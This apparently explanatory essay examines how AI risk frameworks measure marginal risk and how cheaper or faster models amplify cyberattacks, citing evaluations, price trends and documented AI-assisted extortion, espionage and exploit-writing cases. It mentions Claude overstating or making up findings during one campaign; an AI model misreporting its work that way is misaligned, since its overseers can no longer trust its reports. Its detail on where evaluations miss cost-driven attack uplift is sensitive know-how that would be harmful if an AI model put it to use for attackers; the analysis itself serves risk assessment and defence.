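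Google DeepMind's framework uses Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) said that it had sharpened the levels' definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous handling, and that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a level. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. More levels give a company more points at which it might have to act, but they help with the test case only if some of them depend on cost, speed or volume. Rodriguez and colleagues, researchers at the company, had already distinguished throughput uplift from capability uplift in 2025.

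In its framework of early 2025, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely" enable a harm. OpenAI drew partly on this framework for its five criteria. Taken strictly, "uniquely" excludes the test case, because people could already cause the harm with the older model. OpenAI's "net new" criterion avoids this problem by treating the same outcome at a lower cost as a different outcome.

### Compared with what?

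All these tests compare a model with a baseline, and the result can depend more on the choice of baseline than on the model. Suppose the new model carries out an attack for $10. The table compares that cost with three baselines, using invented figures.

| Baseline | Cost of the attack at the baseline | How much cheaper the new model makes it |
|---|---|---|
| A world without modern AI | $2,000 | 200 times |
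| The company's previous model | $1,000 | 100 times |
| A rival's model already on sale | $12 | 1.2 times |

All three comparisons are correct, and each measures a different marginal risk. The first measures everything AI has changed, the second measures what the company's latest work has added, and the third measures what an attacker would gain if they could already buy the rival's model.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Alaga and Chen (2025), divides baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline assumes a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which kind they used.

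OpenAI uses both kinds of baseline in one document. It defines its threshold for biological and chemical weapons relative to the tools of 2021, a pre-AI baseline. It defines its thresholds for AI self-improvement relative to its researchers' work in 2024, when they already had AI models. When its advisers judge whether safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the risk from other companies' models, which is a post-AI baseline. The baselines can differ because thresholds and release decisions serve different purposes. But a statement that a model "adds little risk" means little unless the company names the baseline.

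The case for measuring marginal risk is that it isolates what a decision changes. If attackers can get the same help from a library or a free model, withholding a new model prevents few attacks and deprives defenders of a tool. An estimate of total risk can't show this, since most of that risk would remain whatever the company did. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, accepts that measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, and its objections concern comparisons with competitors.

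A pre-AI baseline has weaknesses of its own. It becomes harder to measure over time, as testers run out of people who have never used AI for the task. It can also overstate the effect of a decision. In the table, refusing to release the new model would not return the cost of an attack to $2,000, because the rival's model would still be on sale.

### Five releases of 20%

The main objection to a post-AI baseline is that it moves. Suppose each new model raises the total risk by 20% compared with the last, and companies accept any increase of up to 25%. Five releases then pass the test, one after another:

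1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49

| Release | Increase over the previous model | Risk compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.20 times |
| 2 | 20% | 1.44 times |
| 3 | 20% | 1.73 times |
| 4 | 20% | 2.07 times |
| 5 | 20% | 2.49 times |

The risk has grown to about two and a half times its starting level, though no single release looked alarming. If the companies had kept the original baseline and set a limit at twice the starting risk, the fourth release would have failed. The same growth could also come from five companies that each release one model and truthfully report that it raised the risk by only a fifth.

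Smaller steps don't solve the problem, because the increases compound. Ten releases that each add 10% multiply the risk by 2.59, slightly more than five releases that each add 20%. A company whose next model would add too much risk in one step could therefore release two intermediate models and end up with about the same total risk.

Efficiency gains are especially likely to arrive in small steps, because developers keep reducing their costs. If each release cuts the cost of an attack by a sixth, the same budget buys 20% more attacks each time. After 26 releases, the cost has fallen more than a hundredfold, and the company has reached the test case without any single jump that would attract attention. Harm grows by the same factor only if cost is still what limits it.

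Alaga and Chen warn of this general pattern, in which each model appears incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state their baseline, disclose more about the factors behind the risk and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes too high. This preparation is necessary because a fixed baseline can only show that the total is rising. By the time it is too high, the models responsible may belong to several companies, and stopping the latest one may achieve little.

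A defender of marginal risk could reply that the problem in the example is a badly chosen limit rather than the method. A company can measure both the latest change and the cumulative change, using the latest to judge a decision and the cumulative to judge whether the situation is still tolerable. This is a good reply, but somebody has to be responsible for the cumulative figure, and one company's framework can limit only that company's own releases.

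### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Some companies allow themselves to reduce safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards only if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it publicly and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

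The reasoning is strongest for deliberate misuse. An attacker refused by one company can go to another, so the refusal may prevent little harm. GovAI points out that accidents work differently. Bad health advice, for example, is likely to do more harm as more people use a model. Users who want ordinary help don't seek out the least careful company, so a rival's poor safeguards don't affect the first company's users unless that company copies them.

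GovAI also doubts that companies can make the comparison reliably, because it is hard to evaluate a competitor's model accurately or to be confident that its safeguards are weaker. A company could mistakenly lower its own protection when the competitor had not raised the risk.

Suppose, in the test case, that the rival's model can carry out the same attack but costs a hundred times as much to use. If the company then weakened the safeguards on its own, cheaper model, attackers would be able to carry out the attack at a hundredth of the cost. A company that compared only capabilities might conclude that attackers would gain nothing, because the two models are equally capable. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would rule out weakening the safeguards, but only if its advisers counted cost when they assessed that risk.

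The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents one kind of race. If every company followed it, none could fall below the careless company that started the process, though that company would set the minimum for all of them. Suppose its safeguards block half of harmful requests and everyone else's block 99%. The others could reduce theirs to 51% and still meet the requirement, and 49 times as many harmful requests would get through. OpenAI's separate condition about overall risk might forbid such a large reduction, but it would be less likely to stop a series of small ones.

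GovAI describes two ways standards could erode. One defector might prompt many companies to lower their safeguards at once, or small increases in risk might accumulate unnoticed, which GovAI calls a "boiling frog" effect. A public announcement helps more against sudden erosion, because it is easy to see. To detect gradual erosion, outsiders would need cumulative figures from every company, measured against a fixed baseline.

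## Measuring cost, speed and volume in AI evaluations, 2025 to 2026

A company can treat a fall in cost as an added risk from a model only if somebody has measured it, and most AI evaluations mainly report a success rate under a fixed budget. Suppose a model succeeds in 22 of 100 attempts, with a limit of 2 million tokens per attempt. If the developer cuts the price per token by 99%, the score will still be about 22%, although the same money now pays for a hundred times as many attempts.

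The result also depends on whether the budget limits tokens or dollars. Under a token limit, a model that needs fewer tokens for the same work gets further before it has to stop, so its score can rise, but a price cut has no effect. Under a dollar limit, lower token use or a lower price can raise the score, so the tester can't tell from the score alone whether the model has become more skilled, uses fewer tokens or has a lower price per token.

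### A price index for cyberattacks

In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a framework for estimating how much cheaper AI makes each phase of a cyberattack. It follows a basket of typical attacks, much as economists measure inflation by following the price of a typical basket of goods.

The researchers chose seven types of attack after analysing more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of other incidents. They favoured attacks that were common, damaging and likely to become easier with AI. The seven types include phishing, malware, denial of service and attacks through unknown flaws.

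The researchers then looked for the bottlenecks. Ten of Google's security experts estimated what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, including the Equifax break-in, without AI. They estimated the working days and direct expenses for each phase, assuming that a Google specialist of median skill did the work. The researchers converted the days into money at $500,000 a year and counted any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost as a bottleneck.

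| Phase of the attack | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tools | 36% | 9 of 13 |
| Studying the target | 19% | 7 |
| Carrying out the aim, such as stealing data | 18% | 5 |
| Exploiting a weakness | 10% | 4 |
| Delivering the tools | 8% | 4 |
| Controlling hijacked machines | 6% | 3 |
| Installing software on them | 3% | 2 |

These shares limit how much AI can save on a whole attack. If AI made preparing the tools and studying the target a hundred times cheaper, the average attack would still cost about 45% as much as before, because the other phases would cost the same. The shares are rough, since only one or two experts estimated them for each attack.

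In the third stage, testers give the model tasks from the bottleneck phases. They record how long it takes, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets. The final stage combines these measurements into a "cost differential score", which is higher for a model that could make attacks much cheaper.

The published trial covered only part of this plan. The experimental model Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, with a limit of 30 commands on each. It succeeded most often at avoiding detection (40%) and least often at exploiting vulnerabilities (about 6%). Rodriguez and colleagues reported success rates and a chart of potential savings by phase, but no numerical cost differential score. The results are now mainly of historical interest because later models are far more capable and later testers allowed much longer attempts.

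Even the full framework might barely register the previous section's test case, a model that is a hundred times cheaper but otherwise the same, because the framework mostly measures the human labour that AI saves. If a model already does a $10,000 job for $100, it saves 99% of the cost. Cutting the model's cost to $1 raises the saving only to 99.99%, although the same budget now buys a hundred times as many attempts. A score based on the ratio of human cost to AI cost would show the change clearly, but the paper gives no formula for its score.

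*Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also emphasises bottlenecks. It argues that success rates on complete attacks don't show a model's progress on the expensive steps, and that once the steps that need experts become cheap, the volume of attacks matters more than whether a model can carry out an attack alone. Like Murphy and Stone, Irregular expects smaller organisations to become targets and has no count of the attacks that high costs have prevented.

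### What one success costs

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes that testers report the expected cost per success alongside the success rate. The table gives the paper's figures for one leading model on two tasks. The last column adds a hypothetical tenfold fall in price.

| Task | Success rate | Cost per run | Expected cost per success | After a tenfold price fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
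| Exploiting misused encryption | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 | $22 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 | $97 |

Runs on the encryption task cost $3.81 on average and 1.7% of them succeeded, which works out to $224 per success. The successful runs cost only $2.87 on average because they stopped when they reached the goal, but an attacker also has to pay for the failures. The network task had a higher success rate, but each success cost over four times as much. Part of the difference is because the test allowed 1,000 steps per run on the network task and 100 on the encryption task.

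If the runs are independent, an attacker who spends $224 has about a 64% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance takes 175 runs and about $667.

The estimate is also uncertain. Irregular doesn't state how many runs it made, but one success in about 60 would give a rate of 1.7%. With so little data, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04% to 9%, which puts the cost per success between $43 and $9,000. The effect of a price cut is much more certain, because a tenfold cut divides the cost per success by ten whatever the true rate is.

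Expected cost per success falls when a model gets cheaper, even if nothing else about it changes. At a hundredth of the price, the encryption task would cost $2.24 per success. Irregular gives the example of an attack whose cost falls from $100,000 to $1,000, and calls this "a legitimate difference" in the model's real-world consequences. A few developers have published cost figures. Anthropic reported the average cost of a trial in one cybersecurity test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI reported GPT-5.2's average cost per success on Irregular's challenges.

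The measure works best for attackers who can try many targets and lose little when they fail. It is a poor guide when a single failure can alert the defender. If the first failure leads the defender to close the only way in, the attacker's chance of success stays at 1.7%, even if attempts are free. If each failure carries a 5% risk of discovery (an invented figure), the attacker succeeds before being discovered about 26% of the time, however little each attempt costs. Irregular therefore thinks that the chance of success in a few attempts matters more than cost when, for example, a state's hackers pursue one sensitive system.

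Costs also differ between attackers. A group that has already built good tools may pay less than the testers did, while a novice who can't reproduce the testers' setup may pay more. Real targets also have defenders and monitoring that many tests leave out, which can make success more expensive and less likely.

If every run fails, there is no cost per success to report. Irregular asks testers to state how much they spent before giving up, because a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. By a standard statistical rule, the true success rate after *n* failures in a row could still be as high as about 3/*n*. So $10,000 of failed runs suggests that a success costs at least about $3,300, while $2 of failed runs suggests only that it costs at least about 67 cents.

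### How long to let a model try

A low score can also mean that the tester stopped too soon. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, Irregular and the AI Security Institute, a British government body, found that models from November 2025 onwards could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times as large as those typical in the field. Earlier models had usually stopped making progress well before reaching budgets of that size.

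Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Even at that limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling.

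A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer tokens per success. If every attempt in this illustration used its whole budget, a success would take 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 million tokens with the small budget and 50 ÷ 0.30 = 167 million with the large one. Successful attempts stop early, but even if they used no tokens, the large budget would require about 117 million per success. On difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success first fell and then rose as the budget grew, because long attempts often continued after a fatal mistake. They suggest testing several budgets to find the one with the lowest cost per success. A tester who wants to know whether a model can do a task at all may need a much larger budget.

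If the price falls to a tenth, an attacker can make each attempt ten times as long for the same money, which is about 3.3 doublings. In AISI's illustration, this would raise the success rate from 5% to about 23%. Ten short attempts would cost the same and have a 40% chance of at least one success, so repetition is better when failure has no consequences. But when one failure alerts the defender, the attacker can spend the savings on a single longer attempt. A cheaper model can therefore help the attacker even when expected cost per success is a poor guide.

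AISI saw a similar pattern in longer exercises. It tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated attacks, a 32-step attack on a company's network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI notes that this required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. Newer models also did better on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the company network attack, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

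In later work, AISI found that the newest models scored even higher when given more than 100 million tokens. Outside security, a tenfold increase in budget also raised performance on a set of software engineering tasks by about 25%. Results from METR, another group that tests AI models, suggest that some software tasks benefit less from very large budgets.

The token budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. AISI measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the task length, measured in human working time, at which its success rate falls to 50%. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that the horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. With 50 million, it doubled every 40 to 50 days. Over half a year, doubling every 80 days multiplies the horizon by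 about five, and doubling every 45 days by about 16.

A low token limit understates what models can do, but it still lets testers compare them. In May 2026, AISI explained that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded so often that it could not calculate their time horizons. A change in the price of tokens does not affect scores under either a low or a high token limit, so the model in the test case would get the same score as its predecessor under both.

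Attackers can also spend money to improve a model's performance before they use it. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei describes a Princeton study in which about $36 of computing raised an AI agent's success rate on a set of security exercises by more than 40% relative to its starting level. The exercises were much simpler than a real attack, and how much the agent could improve depended on whether earlier actions had lasting effects on the system. Still, a test of the unimproved agent would have understated what someone with $36 could achieve. Wei recommends that testers report a curve of performance against computing cost instead of a single score. If computing became cheaper, the same $36 would buy more of it, which would appear as a move along the curve.

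### How fast prices fall, and when a result expires

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell 13-fold a year. In one case, reaching the same score cost about 30 cents per question with an OpenAI model from January 2025 and 0.04 cents with another model less than 18 months later.

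Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds a five- to tenfold yearly fall between April 2024 and November 2025. It attributes about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) adjusts list prices for differences in capability, speed and other features, and finds a yearly fall of 71%, or about 3.4-fold. The table applies each rate to Irregular's encryption task.

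| Estimate | Fall in price per year | $224 after one year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | 13 times | $17 | 11 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5 to 10 times | $22 to $45 | 12 to 17 months |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 3.4 times | $65 | 22 months |

None of the three measured the cost of cyberattacks, so applying their rates to attacks is an assumption. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article also expected the price of finished, checked work to fall much more slowly than the price of reaching a given test score, because finished work includes retries and human review. This matters less for attackers who can tolerate many failures. Another reader pointed out that investors may be subsidising current prices. Subsidised prices help an attacker as much as genuine savings do, but they can rise if the subsidy ends.

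Most of the fall in prices comes from new models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports that the prices of models already on sale fell by only 14% a year on average, and rose by about 11% a year when heavily used models were given more weight. A hundredfold price cut on an existing model is therefore unusual. The same ability normally becomes cheaper because a developer releases a new model, and the release gives that developer an occasion to test it. But a different developer may have tested the old model, and its report can remain accurate about that model long after attackers have switched to a cheaper one.

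Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most advanced models on benchmarks instead rose by 3 to 18 times a year, because the models were larger and wrote more tokens before answering. An attacker who needs the newest abilities may have to pay more each year, but one who can use last year's abilities pays much less.

The conclusion that an attack is too expensive stops being true when its cost falls to what attackers will pay. If a success costs $10,000 and the relevant attackers would pay up to $1,000, the table implies that this takes 11 to 22 months. Conclusions about the newest abilities may become outdated soonest. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 75 a year just after a model first reached it, and by a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. If the initial rate lasted, a tenfold fall would take a little over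 six months.

Irregular suggests that testers avoid giving false reassurance by repeating their tests regularly or by reporting token counts as well as dollar costs. Token counts let a reader update the cost when the model's price changes. They are less useful if another model replaces it, because the new model may need more or fewer tokens for the same task. CSIS recommends recurring evaluations and a reassessment after "material changes in model performance". A price cut alone would not trigger that reassessment, so its effect would show up only in the recurring evaluations.

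### From test scores to annual losses

A cost per success doesn't show how many attacks will follow or how much damage they will do. Murray and colleagues tried to estimate both in nine risk models published in December 2025, which multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. The starting values, for a world with little or no AI, came from incident data and case studies, and one expert reviewed each model.

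The researchers calculated an attack's chance of success by dividing the attack into steps and multiplying the chances of completing each one. Small gains at each step can therefore compound. In an invented example, an attack has five steps that each succeed 60% of the time, so the whole attack succeeds about 8% of the time. Raising each step to 70% more than doubles that, to about 17%.

To connect the models to AI tests, the researchers next chose two sets of security exercises, Cybench and BountyBench, and asked experts how each factor would change if an AI could solve exercises up to a given difficulty. The experts gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range. A computer then drew many random values from these ranges and multiplied them to produce a range of annual losses.

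With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. They fell in the other two, espionage by the most capable groups and ransomware attacks on large companies. The proposed explanation was that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But the estimators also gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which can lower the average by itself and may explain part of the falls.

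The results depend heavily on guesswork. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates for eight other scenarios by role-playing five different experts, and one person checked its answers for implausible values.

For the scenario that both the language model and the human experts assessed, the model's estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were as much as 70% lower. The experts also disagreed with one another far more about quantities than about chances. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was only a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. A cheaper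 model would probably amplify harm mostly by increasing the number of attackers and attempts, and estimates of such quantities are the least reliable.

The nine risk models would show no change in the test case. Their estimates of AI's effect come from benchmark scores, so an AI model with the same scores at a hundredth of the price gets the same estimate for every factor, including the number of attempts. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) compare their approach with DeepMind's and explain that they emphasize likelihood over cost because likelihood may apply to more kinds of risk. That may be right for biological weapons, where laboratory skill can matter more than the price of advice, but it leaves a gap for cyberattacks that people can repeat cheaply. The gap comes from the choice of inputs, since the formula includes the number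 of attempts and the methodology accepts other evidence, such as incident reports.

### Trials with people

Researchers can replace some of the guesses with measurements by watching people work with and without AI. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that such "uplift" studies compare people working alone with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. They measure uplift as a ratio:

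uplift = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people alone

Suppose, with invented figures, that people alone complete 10% of the tasks, the AI alone completes 40%, and people with the AI complete 50%. The uplift is the ratio of 50% to 10%, or 5. The result for the AI alone matters for volume because an attacker could run many copies of a model that needs no human partner. If people alone complete nothing and people with the AI complete something, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

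The outcome of an uplift study can depend on which part of a job the researchers test. CSIS compares two studies in biology. In one, the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with an advanced AI model as for people with only the Internet. In the other, 153 people did practical laboratory work, and AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed the whole sequence of steps. The two results are compatible if people are limited mainly by practical skill or materials, which a better plan doesn't supply.

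Having 4.7 times the odds of success means an uplift of less than 4.7, and the size of the uplift depends on how many people succeed without AI. If 10% succeed without it, the rate rises to 34%, an uplift of 3.4. If 40% do, the rate rises to 76%, an uplift of 1.9. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that AI had no effect, because the trial may have been too small to detect one. To support a claim of safety, Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to show that any effect is too small to matter.

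They found that earlier studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had too few participants, lacked comparison groups or used incompatible methods. They recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold uplift. A study of that size could easily miss a twofold uplift, but three successive models that each doubled people's performance would together raise it eightfold.

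Uplift studies can register a gain in speed if they measure work per hour. If a faster model lets people finish ten tasks an hour instead of five, the uplift doubles. These studies would normally miss a price cut, because the researchers pay for the AI and participants have no reason to use it more when it becomes cheaper. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest varying how much computing the AI may use. This could show what people would achieve if they could afford more computing, but not how many more people would try.

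Large studies take months, while advanced models change from week to week. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, based on how scores and uplift were related in earlier studies. They would reserve new trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts. A model that differed from its predecessor only in price would have the same scores and therefore the same forecast, which would not prompt a new trial.

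## What AI has changed in real attacks and repairs, 2025 to 2026

Unlike tests of what attackers could do with an AI model, records of real attacks show what some have done with one. In most of the well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, attackers committed familiar crimes on a larger scale and with fewer people.

### Familiar attacks, fewer attackers

In August 2025, The Japan Times (2025) reported that a hacker had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations within about a month and extort money from them. The victims included health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. If all 17 received a demand in that range, the demands totalled between $1.3 million and $8.5 million, though victims can refuse to pay.

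Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said one person working with AI agents could now do what might have taken a team of sophisticated attackers, according to OODA Loop. Stealing data and demanding money for it was already a common crime, so this looks like throughput uplift, but it would be capability uplift if the hacker could never have assembled such a team.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), which described the extortion case, also gives clearer examples of capability uplift. One person sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, and apparently could not have built its main parts without Claude. North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs under false identities, although some could not on their own write basic code or communicate professionally in English. The fraud was years old, but the time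 it took to train workers had limited its scale. AI therefore gave individual workers a new ability and let the organisers run more of the same fraud.

Anthropic's report of November 2025 described an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people made decisions at perhaps four to six points in each operation. The group broke into only a few of its targets, mostly with existing tools. If human labour was what limited the group, doing only 10% to 20% of the work itself would let it run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes overstated or made up findings, and people had to check them.

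A case Amazon reported in February 2026 is closer to pure amplification. A Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attacker relied on weak passwords and exposed settings, as Mirai's operators had ten years earlier, and moved on when a target was well defended. Amazon concluded that the attacker's advantage was efficiency and scale, not greater technical skill.

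OpenAI similarly found in its October 2025 threat report that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster, and it saw no new offensive abilities coming from its models. That may be changing. In November 2026, Google reported that criminals were using language models and AI agents to work out vulnerabilities from security patches, according to the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Researchers automated part of that work in 2008, but attackers now have a general-purpose tool for it.

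For many attacks, it is impossible to tell whether AI was used. Grantham-Philips and colleagues also report a break-in to an unclassified CIA system in November 2026. It was not clear who was responsible or whether they had used AI.

### 181 exploits against two

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the hardest case to classify. Carlini and colleagues tested it on Firefox flaws that Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found and Mozilla had since patched. Opus 4.6 had turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, and in 29 more attempts it got part of the way to controlling the program. These are counts of attempts, and several may have used the same flaw.

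Suppose both models made 300 attempts at $10 each (both numbers are invented). Each success would then have cost $1,500 with Opus 4.6 and about $17 with Mythos Preview. On this view, the newer model was 90 times as efficient, and someone with enough money could have got the same 181 exploits from the older one.

But that assumes the older model would eventually succeed on every flaw that the newer one can exploit. If a task is beyond a model, more attempts only add to the cost. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports three other tests, in which the size of Mythos Preview's lead looks very different.

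| Test | Mythos Preview | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: successful attempts | 181 | 2 (Opus 4.6) | about 90 |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved as intended, out of 898 | 157 | 15 (Opus 4.6) | about 10 |
| ExploitBench: flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | 21 | 0 (every other model in the same setup) | undefined |
| Simulated theft from 12 cryptocurrency programs | $35 million | about $20 million (next-best model) | about 1.75 |

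ExploitBench provides the best evidence of a new capability. It tests models on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 software, and full success means running any code the attacker chooses. Each model had six attempts at each flaw, three in each of two versions of the test, so a model that never succeeded failed 246 times. By the 3/*n* rule, its true average success rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The older models might therefore still succeed occasionally, though they would need far more attempts. One other model fully exploited two of the flaws when it ran with proprietary supporting software, so the tools around a model also affect what it can do.

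The gap between the models on ExploitGym looks more like a difference in speed, because each attempt stopped after two hours and Opus 4.6 might have solved more tasks with more time. The attempts also ran with some security protections switched off. In a further test, Carlini and colleagues ran the models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took full control of none.

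Human specialists were already writing browser exploits, so a well-funded group of them gets throughput uplift from the model. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training got capability uplift when they asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. However, they were professional programmers at the company that built the model, and an ordinary criminal might get worse results.

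AI may give even specialists something they would not have produced themselves. Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's developers, and another expert had once discussed a plan for exploiting a particular V8 flaw but quickly dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out the plan, and its exploit worked almost every time, while the published ones depended partly on chance. The two experts might have succeeded if they had put in the work. If so, the result is new, but cheaper expert labour can explain it, as with the attacks that Herley thought possible but not worth the effort.

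Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for these tasks. According to Carlini and colleagues, its abilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it better at writing patches. Mythos Preview did things that earlier models had failed to do in the same tests, so the result is not an efficiency gain, even though its cause was general. It is best described as a new capability for AI models that gives experts mainly throughput uplift and some other people capability uplift.

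Searching for flaws with the model was fairly cheap. A thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. If "several dozen" means 40, the average cost per finding was about $500.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) disputes that Mythos Preview is better at finding vulnerabilities than other models. The exploit tests don't settle this, since all the models on ExploitBench could trigger the flaws they were given and differed in how far they could get afterwards. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview as in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. This is evidence that Mythos Preview is better at searching, but the Firefox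 versions differed and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

Other models soon reached a similar level. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. By September, less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced, OpenAI's Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5.5 completed 34 of 50 tasks in another security test without safeguards, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). For customers without special access, the safeguards blocked every task at the first request.

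### How quickly attackers use new flaws

If AI makes exploits easier to write, attackers should start using new flaws sooner. Several companies measure this timing, but they define it differently. Mandiant, Google's security company, averages the time between a patch and the first known attack, counting attacks before the patch as negative days. VulnCheck, which sells information on vulnerabilities, reports the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication. Rapid7, another security company, found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

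| Period | Mandiant: average days from patch to attack | VulnCheck: attacked by the day of publication | Rapid7: attacked within a week of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2019 | 63 | | |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 | | |
| 2021 to 2022 | 32 | | |
| 2023 | 5 | | |
| 2024 | | 24% | |
| 2025 | about −7 | 29% | |
| July to September 2026 | | | 71% |

Modern AI can't explain the early part of this trend. Mandiant's average had already halved by 2021 to 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. AI probably doesn't explain much of the fall to five days in 2023 either, since Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much later model, solved only about 6% of the exploitation challenges in Google DeepMind's trial.

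The average can also fall because attackers use more unknown flaws, even if nobody writes exploits faster. Suppose attackers use ten flaws, five of them 20 days before the patch and five 30 days after it. The average is five days. If they instead use seven before the patch and three after, with the same timing, the average falls to −5 days.

AI is a more plausible contributor in 2025 and 2026, when models were more capable and Google saw attackers using them to study patches. But none of these measures compares attackers who use AI with those who don't, so they can't be used to estimate AI's share.

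Rapid7's figure covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. By November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and knew of attacks on only two.

Quick attacks matter most to owners who patch quickly, and many owners don't. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports data from 1,293 companies, where between 86% and 97% of unrepaired serious flaws had been open for more than 90 days. Flaws that are repaired slowly pile up in any count of open flaws, so these figures don't mean that companies usually take that long. Suppose a company discovers 100 flaws a month, fixes 90 of them after a week and leaves the other ten for two years. About 80% of its open flaws will be more than 90 days old.

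### Thousands of reports, hundreds of patches

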